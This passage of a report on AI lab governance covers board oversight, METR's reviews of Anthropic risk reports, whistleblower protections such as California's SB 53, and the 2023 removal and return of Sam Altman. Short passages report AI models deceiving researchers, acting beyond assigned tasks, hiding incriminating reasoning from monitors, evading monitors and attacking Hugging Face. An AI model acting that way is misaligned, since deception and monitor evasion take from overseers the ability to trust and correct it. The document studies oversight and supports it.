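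Kolter and Christiano, the two exceptions, do not have that problem. The 2025 commitments gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, and it named Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests the motive may have been public relations. Even so, Christiano is an unusual choice for a company that wants a compliant director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also asked people to judge labs by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and his own committee should be judged the same way.

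Outsiders can't judge the committee's influence from OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, because they don't know how the company made it. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Citing The Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks.

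It is not publicly known whether the committee demanded this, approved it or heard about it afterwards. If managers shelved the model on their own initiative, they deserve credit, but the episode is not evidence that directors can restrain them. A Foundation director could settle the question by comparing when the committee first saw the test results with when the decision was made.

Weeks earlier OpenAI had released the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's public case for that release, leaves the same gap. It describes delays, new safeguards and a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face attack, but does not mention the committee.

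### What outside reviewers can tell a board

A board that lacks technical knowledge can get help from outside experts. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the danger that models might pursue aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would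 detect a higher risk.

A director who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the warning. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, the reassurance weakens with each more capable model, and the company is trying to build more capable models.

The review also had limits that a board should know about. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Jurkovic and colleagues could test the company's reasoning but could not search its records for omissions. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

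METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it could publish less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to withhold them from the public, but not from Anthropic's directors. The directors could ask for the full version and question the researchers with no managers present.

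Full access does not guarantee a clear answer. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very unsure about it. They can also disagree on important points. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. They had been more critical of the company's February report, which they thought did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk.

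Reviewers like these can tell a board whether an argument is sound and what evidence is missing, but not how much risk to accept. Their findings also cover only the models they examined. The board should choose the reviewers and receive their report directly, since managers who hire reviewers can also decide not to hire them again.

### Why safety is harder to supervise than profit

A safety mission, like other public purposes, has no agreed measure of success comparable to profit. The most obvious measure, the absence of a disaster, is close to useless over short periods. Christiano puts the chance of catastrophe in the next year at 4 percent. Suppose a more optimistic director puts it at 0.4 percent. Christiano would then see a 96 percent chance of a year without catastrophe, and the director a 99.6 percent chance. Such a year would do almost nothing to settle their disagreement, though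 the founder could easily present it as proof of good judgement.

Test results give directors more information, but they can show a model improving in one respect and worsening in another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It was better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, less likely to include incriminating information there, and sometimes able to evade monitors when researchers told it to.

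Fewer flags might therefore mean better behaviour, better concealment or both. OpenAI has reason to favour the first explanation, since the evasion came largely from tests in which researchers had instructed the model to evade. OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing the unwelcome result. But the two findings don't combine into a single score that a director can read. Someone has to decide how much each one matters, and in a lab with a revered founder, the founder is likely to make that decision.

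Companies can also change the standards they judge their models by. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. The new thresholds may well be better, because knowledge of these dangers is improving quickly. But directors who compare the two reports need to check whether a model passed the second only because the test became easier.

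OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so when Astra did. The company therefore worked out the necessary safeguards while preparing to release the model, then judged them sufficient. They may have been sufficient, but nobody could compare them with a standard written before OpenAI had an interest in releasing the model.

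A board can avoid part of this difficulty by asking management, before testing begins, to write down which results would stop a release and who would have to agree to any exception. Some of those limits will turn out to be badly chosen, and the directors will have to revise them. They should require the founder to argue for each revision at a board meeting, with the head of safety testing present and the original wording available to everyone.

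## Building whistleblower channels that bypass the leader

The people who ran a safety test are the most likely to know if a founder has misdescribed it. A whistleblower channel gives them a protected way to report wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. Most large companies have one, but the reports often go to people who work for the chief executive. The Legion of Christ's private vow had a similar flaw, since it sent members' complaints up towards Maciel, the order's founder. A channel does little to check a leader who can read the reports first, choose which ones to investigate or work out who sent them.

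### What research says about people who speak up

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. When someone other than management exposed a fraud, it was an employee in 17 percent of cases, an auditor in 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 7 percent, although looking for fraud is part of the job for auditors and the SEC. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

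Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, people who expose fraud against the government can often claim part of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent in others. Such rewards would be hard to copy for AI safety, because a lab that cuts its testing short may not have defrauded anyone, in which case there would be no recovered money to share.

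*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzes more than a million reports that employees of over 900 listed American companies made through hotlines run by NAVEX Global. Companies with more internal reports went on to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The hotlines may not be the reason, since well-run companies may be better at both encouraging reports and avoiding lawsuits. Still, a director should not take a year without hotline calls as good news.

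### The parts of a working channel

Everyone who might see a danger at a lab should be able to report it. This includes contractors and outside evaluators, who do much of the pre-release testing that tries to make models misbehave, and former employees, who may feel free to talk only after leaving.

Whistleblowers should be able to report serious dangers as well as crimes, because much of what could go wrong at a lab is legal. A sensible standard is that they reasonably believe what they report. Few would risk reporting if they had to be right, and investigators are supposed to find out whether they are.

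A whistleblower's report should go to a named director who does not work for the chief executive, or to an outside firm that answers to that director. If the lab has a separate body to protect its mission, such as Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, that body could also receive a copy of any report about safety.

Most policies understate how hard it is to keep a reporter anonymous. Software can hide the reporter's name, but if only four people ran a test, the details in the report narrow the search to those four. An investigator can request records from several teams at once, so that the request doesn't reveal which test prompted it. The investigator also needs a way to question the reporter, such as a two-way anonymous mailbox. This would have left Rigpa's managers with less of an excuse for not investigating.

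Whistleblowers need a reply within days and regular updates after that. Otherwise they can't tell whether anyone is investigating or judge when to take the matter elsewhere.

If a whistleblower's report concerns the leader, a written rule should automatically keep the leader from seeing it, choosing the investigator or disciplining the whistleblower. Directors who admire the leader will find it painful to impose such a rule during a dispute, so they should adopt it beforehand.

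The channel's rules must also specify when a whistleblower may report outside the company. Reporting to a regulator should always be allowed, but going to the press is a harder case because a leaked description of a lab's security could help someone steal a dangerous model. One reasonable compromise would protect public disclosure when harm is imminent, or when the company and the regulator have both had a fixed time to act and done nothing, provided that the whistleblower leaves out details an attacker could use.

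### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. If they refused to sign or broke the agreement, they could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. According to the San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI's safety research team in February 2024, later described the same terms to a Senate committee.

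The day after the Vox story, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. He said he had not known about the provision, should have known, and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published incorporation papers for the entity that held employees' equity. Altman had signed the papers, which included the power to cancel that equity. His signature shows that the papers reached him, though not that he read the clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

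Altman's statement that OpenAI had never used the power may well be true, but the threat could work without being carried out. Most people will sign away a right they might never use to keep a large part of their savings. Because the agreement was secret, neither the public nor a regulator could tell how many former employees had something to say. Press coverage ended the practice, which might have continued if everyone had signed. A director could have discovered it much earlier by asking for the papers OpenAI gave employees on their last day.

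In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws, which cover illegal acts, did not help with risks that no law yet addressed. They asked AI companies to:

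- stop banning criticism about risks, and stop using equity to punish it;
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff discuss risks openly as long as they protected trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The last request is the most contentious, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. The hotline met part of the second request, but it was not an independent body, and staff who had just learned about the exit agreements had reason to distrust it.

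### Retaliation claims in 2026

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his attempts to add safeguards to the chatbot Grok. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to the company's leadership. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

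Kim's suit portrays Elon Musk as wanting proper safety testing and Ba as ignoring him. If that is accurate, Kim needed a route around his supervisor more than one around the founder. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Kim had complained repeatedly to his supervisors, which is where most companies tell people to start.

The dispute at OpenAI over Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led product policy, is harder to interpret. She had opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026. The company's stated reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), which summarizes The Wall Street Journal. Landymore quotes Beiermeister's reply that the allegation is "absolutely false". OpenAI said her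 departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues see the case as part of a pattern but concede that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation, and OpenAI couldn't easily prove that it wasn't. A lab could avoid some of this uncertainty by having an independent director review the dismissal of anyone who has raised a safety concern in the past year. The director would have to examine the evidence for the stated reason before the dismissal took effect, which would protect honest companies as well as honest employees.

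In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). They published a letter they had sent to the company's leaders, and OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

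In early October, Nolan wrote that the public did not know exactly what the three had shared or with whom. Some of it reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to guard. But Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact when two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, came in for six days to examine the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was therefore letting outside safety groups in on its own terms while punishing staff for allegedly disclosing information outside those terms. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

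### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds that month, though more companies probably meet them now as the industry has grown.

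The strongest protections apply to "covered employees", whom the California Legislature defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition might cover only the safety team or also everyone who works on information security. LawAI expects that courts may have to decide.

Covered employees may report violations of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

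Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows such a danger or violation. The developer may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent it, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general.

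The larger companies must also run an internal process that lets covered employees report anonymously. Employees need only act in good faith to use it. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response, and share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

SB 53 excuses a company from sharing a whistleblower's report with any officer or director accused in it of wrongdoing, but the clause does not forbid anyone to show it to that person. It also doesn't specify who should investigate. If the chief executive is accused, his deputies would normally still receive the report because they are officers too.

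An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence. The company may have to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

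### Where critics think SB 53 falls short

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors, as a California Assembly committee analysis shows, but legislators removed that protection before the final vote. The San Francisco Public Press traces most of the narrowing of the bill's whistleblower protections to amendments in the first week of September 2025. It contrasts SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard.

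Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the newspaper that giving too many people these protections could lead to more unfair use, and that labs had a legitimate worry about trade secrets. The worry about trade secrets is a reason to control what people disclose and to whom, but a contractor who reports privately to the attorney general reveals no more than an employee who does the same.

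SB 53 lets covered employees warn about a foreseeable catastrophe before anyone has been harmed. The San Francisco Public Press says the law offers no other protection before harm occurs. That criticism goes too far, because protecting these warnings is the law's main point for covered employees. The more serious problem is how large the danger must be. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify.

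This threshold excludes incidents like the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If an engineer had warned that May that the agents were exchanging messages and might break out of their test environment, the engineer could have pointed to a loss of control, but would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The attack caused far less harm than that, and OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

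LawAI also points out that employees need only good faith to use the anonymous process, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. An employee who reports a sincere but poorly founded worry may therefore have no claim under the act if their manager works out who sent it and retaliates. SB 53 does not explicitly stop companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters. According to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig has argued that a good-faith standard throughout would be simpler for employees.

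Even a successful report may achieve little. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of the act's reporting rules, but has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, a trivial amount for these companies, though damages in a private lawsuit could be much larger.

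In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The changes Constantin describes would require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents and to strengthen cybersecurity. They would give the public more information but would not widen the group of people who can safely report a danger.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, leaves whistleblower protection to the state's existing labour law. That law may protect whistleblowers better than California's does, because it covers people who reasonably believe that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and a danger to one person can be enough.

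The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people and gives them more ways to report. It covers contractors, shareholders and board members, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Companies must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Act applies these rules to breaches of the act, though it is less clear that they would help a researcher in San Francisco than one in Dublin.

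Congress has considered giving AI workers similar protection across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the Grassley bill the strongest federal proposal, partly because it covers dangers to national security that are not yet illegal. The amendment would also protect contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, includes a whistleblower section. None of the three had become law as of August 2026.

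| | Dangers that break no law | Contractors | Going public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risks only | No | Not protected | In force |
| New York, existing labour law | Yes, if substantial and specific | Yes | Not protected | In force |
| EU directive | Mostly breaches of EU law | Yes | Protected in some cases | In force |
| Federal amendment | Yes, if substantial and specific | Yes | Covers reports to the government and inside the company | Pending in August 2026 |

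### If the report is about the chief executive

Labs' own policies can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns includes an anonymous hotline and bans retaliation. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. That version also let staff anonymously report violations of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out. Reports about that officer were to go to at least one director.

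Suppose a lab in San Francisco has copied that reporting rule and is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply. One of its researchers tests whether a new model can help make biological weapons. The model gives dangerous help in 9 of 40 trials, above the lab's limit of 4. A week later, with the release three weeks away, she reads in the board's minutes that the chief executive said the model had passed.

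She is almost certainly a covered employee because her job is to assess this kind of risk, but a colleague who saw the same minutes and works on the chatbot's speed might not be covered.

Under the lab's policy, she should report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy has a separate route for complaints about that officer, but none for complaints about the chief executive, to whom the officer reports. The officer may be brave and take the matter to the board the same day. If not, she can use the anonymous process that SB 53 requires, but only three people ran the trials, so her identity would be easy to guess. The company has a month to update her and up to three months to share her report with the directors, by which time the model will have been out for weeks.

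She could write to a director herself. SB 53 protects reports to "a person with authority over the covered employee", which probably includes a member of the company's board, though that provision doesn't mention directors. It is less clear whether the provision covers reports to a mission body outside the company. Anthropic's trustees do not manage staff, and Zico Kolter is not a director of OpenAI's commercial company. Employees may therefore be unsure whether they can safely report to the people whose job is to protect a lab's mission. A lab could fix this in one sentence of its policy by naming those people as authorized recipients and promising to treat reports to them like any other protected report.

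The attorney general is a safer choice legally. To qualify, the researcher needs reasonable cause to believe either that the release creates a catastrophic danger or that the company has violated SB 53. Her test results may support the first belief. It is less clear that the lie to the board was a violation. SB 53 forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a chief executive who misleads his own directors may not be speaking for the developer. If the lab repeats the claim in its published safety report, the violation is much clearer. The company would still have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, for example because the chief executive had seen earlier, more favourable results.

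Her protection is doubtful if she takes the test results to a member of Congress, who LawAI warns may not count as a "federal authority". She probably loses it if she sends them to an outside safety group or a reporter. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, said after the OpenAI firings that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organizations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. But the release is three weeks away, and the attorney general's office may have nobody who can interpret her results, which an outside evaluator might understand within a day.

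The lab's directors could spare her most of this by giving every safety tester the name and phone number of one director. They would also promise that serious test failures will reach that director within 24 hours and that nobody can release the model until the director has replied. She could then report the 9 trials as an ordinary part of her job, without having to accuse the chief executive of anything.

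## Investigating and removing a founder

Directors who receive a serious complaint about a founder have to find out whether it is true and decide whether the founder can stay. OpenAI's board faced both tasks in autumn 2023. It dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. Several people involved have since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, so outsiders can follow most of what happened.

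### The complaints against Altman

OpenAI's board had six members. Three were company insiders: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

The independent directors also had complaints. Toner testified that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*. An employee told McCauley that Microsoft had let people in India use an early version of ChatGPT before finishing a mandatory safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, according to a New Yorker article that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* (2026).

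Altman's own executives also complained about him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wrote down her criticisms in September 2022 and apparently shared them with him. She objected to his constant changes of priority and to hearing his concerns about her work from other people (Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). She later testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not think he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

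Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In a deposition from October 2025, published online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left. At the independent directors' request, he then wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

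The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and some of its claims were things she said others had told her. Sutskever suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not check the claims with them himself because, he said, it "didn't occur to me". He also could not remember discussing with the other directors whether to interview the witnesses. When a lawyer asked about one of the memo's examples, the safety review of a new model, he conceded that his knowledge of it had been secondhand.

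### From the vote to the reinstatement

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive.

Sutskever told Altman of his dismissal the next day by video call. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to keep his job. He quit within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports that three more people left that day, including the director of research. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the dismissal moments before it happened. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to close a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell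 shares. Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that the deal would go ahead only if Altman came back.

Over the weekend, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that Altman's dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to financial, safety or security issues. Employees still did not know why he had been dismissed. At one meeting, executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves, resign or watch the executive team quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Sutskever recalls the executives arguing that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, which would betray its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission.

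The directors also talked briefly with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembers the other directors as much more supportive. He did not know which side had approached the other first. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended.

By Sunday evening Murati was trying to bring Altman back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming company Twitch (*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*). In a second statement, they blamed Altman's lack of transparency for undermining their supervision of the company, but again gave no example.

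Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI group, and offered to hire everyone at OpenAI. On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter to the directors threatening to accept the offer. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a talk by Murati. Field puts the number above 750. Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever signed too.

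The two sides settled on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. The departing directors insisted on an outside investigation. The employees' share sale eventually went ahead.

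### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of their findings, declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. It concluded that they had the discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These conclusions are consistent, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing he has done obliges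 it to.

The finding about safety is narrower than it sounds. Murati's and McCauley's examples both involved safety reviews, but a director could treat them as evidence about Altman's honesty without believing that any particular product was dangerous.

OpenAI did not say in the summary what had destroyed the directors' trust or whether any accusation against Altman was true. PYMNTS notes that the company has not released the full report. Altman told The New Yorker he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on it. A person with direct knowledge called this an "outright lie". Some directors thought doubts about the report could make another investigation necessary.

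Critics also doubt that the investigation was independent. During the negotiations, Altman had texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor in charge of the investigation. The final arrangement matched his proposal. Still, the evidence is too weak to support Mowshowitz's description of the investigation as "mostly fake". WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, which did not help Altman, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. But Altman helped choose the people who received the findings, and the findings remain secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the investigation was independent.

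### What the 2026 trial added

In May 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit rejected his claims about OpenAI's for-profit structure (Dechert, 2026), but it did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors.

Toner testified that no single event had caused Altman's dismissal. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati said that Altman had created chaos and sometimes deceived her, but she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

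Altman denied the central charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He blamed misunderstandings and criticized how the directors had handled his removal (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said that Altman had always been honest in their direct dealings. Taylor said that Altman had been open about potential conflicts of interest, disclosing them before any formal policy change. OpenAI's lawyers accused Musk's side of abandoning its actual claims in favor of character assassination, according to EM360Tech's *Can Sam Altman restore investor confidence after Elon Musk lawsuit*.

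Altman has a fair complaint about procedure, because the people who judged him relied heavily on one executive's account and never asked for his. On the substance, his defenders' testimony is weaker evidence than it seems, because Murati's complaint was that he told different people different things. Altman could have been honest with Achiam, as Achiam says, and still have done what Murati described.

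Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Murati and Sutskever now run other AI companies, and Achiam and Taylor hold positions at OpenAI. Sutskever estimated that his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion. His criticism is somewhat more credible because damaging the company could have lost him a lot of money. The testimony shows that several people who worked closely with Altman had stopped trusting him. It doesn't establish how much of his behavior was deception and how much was a manager avoiding conflict by telling people what they wanted to hear, which is closer to how Altman describes his own failings.

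### Why the board reversed itself

More than nine in ten employees signed the letter, but loyalty to Altman may not explain every signature. Sutskever and Murati, the two signatories who knew most about the complaints, had helped to make them. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and Murati has given much the same reason for her own actions. Other employees who hesitated got pleading calls from colleagues. Once 600 people have signed, a doubter who refuses may be choosing to stay at a company that most of their colleagues will leave. The first hundred signatures are therefore much better evidence of loyalty than the last hundred.

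Even Altman's critics had a financial reason to want him back, because their share sale seemed to depend on him. Sutskever said he had not been worried about his own equity, but few people would admit to such a motive. OpenAI could test whether equity mattered by comparing when each person signed the letter calling for his return with how much stock they were about to sell. If recent hires with nothing to sell signed as quickly as everyone else, equity would look like a minor cause.

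Investors had no vote on the board, but they had influence because Thrive could withhold money from employees and Microsoft could offer them jobs, which made a mass resignation nearly painless. Microsoft's power had limits, though. The reporter Elizabeth Lopatto, covering the trial, noted that Microsoft suggested new directors during the crisis and that OpenAI accepted only one of them, much later.

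The order of events helps a little to separate these explanations. In a text to Murati early on Monday, Altman asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If he was right, they were wavering before the staff letter existed, under pressure from executives and investors alone. But that pressure was not enough to make them reinstate him, since they then hired Shear. They gave in after the letter and Microsoft's job offer, which arrived within hours of each other. The directors' private messages from that Monday might show whether the letter or the offer worried them more.

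Poor preparation made all these pressures harder to resist. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that some trial witnesses faulted the directors' lawyers, while outside experts thought poor governance was more likely to blame. The directors may also have kept quiet because most of the screenshots came from Murati, and publishing them would have exposed her.

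Murati campaigned for Altman even though she had supplied much of the evidence and the directors had gone through their reasons with her, so silence cannot be the whole explanation. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to make the decision look legitimate and did not realize that her own support would have done that.

Most plausibly, the directors' silence united people who had different reasons for wanting Altman back. A verified example of deception would not have satisfied his admirers or Thrive, but it might have persuaded a third of the staff to wait, which would have made Microsoft's offer less threatening. Nobody can confirm this from one case, though founders at two other companies left under different conditions.

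### Kalanick at Uber and Neumann at WeWork

Travis Kalanick co-founded the ride-hailing company Uber. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer there, published an account of sexual harassment and the personnel department's refusal to deal with it. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to examine its culture, and a second law firm to investigate individual complaints. Uber dismissed more than 20 employees. In June the board adopted Holder's recommendations, and Kalanick went on leave. A week later five large investors with about 40 percent of the votes demanded by letter that he resign, and he did so that day.

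More than 1,000 Uber employees petitioned for Kalanick's return. They were a small minority of the staff, and no large company was offering to hire them all.

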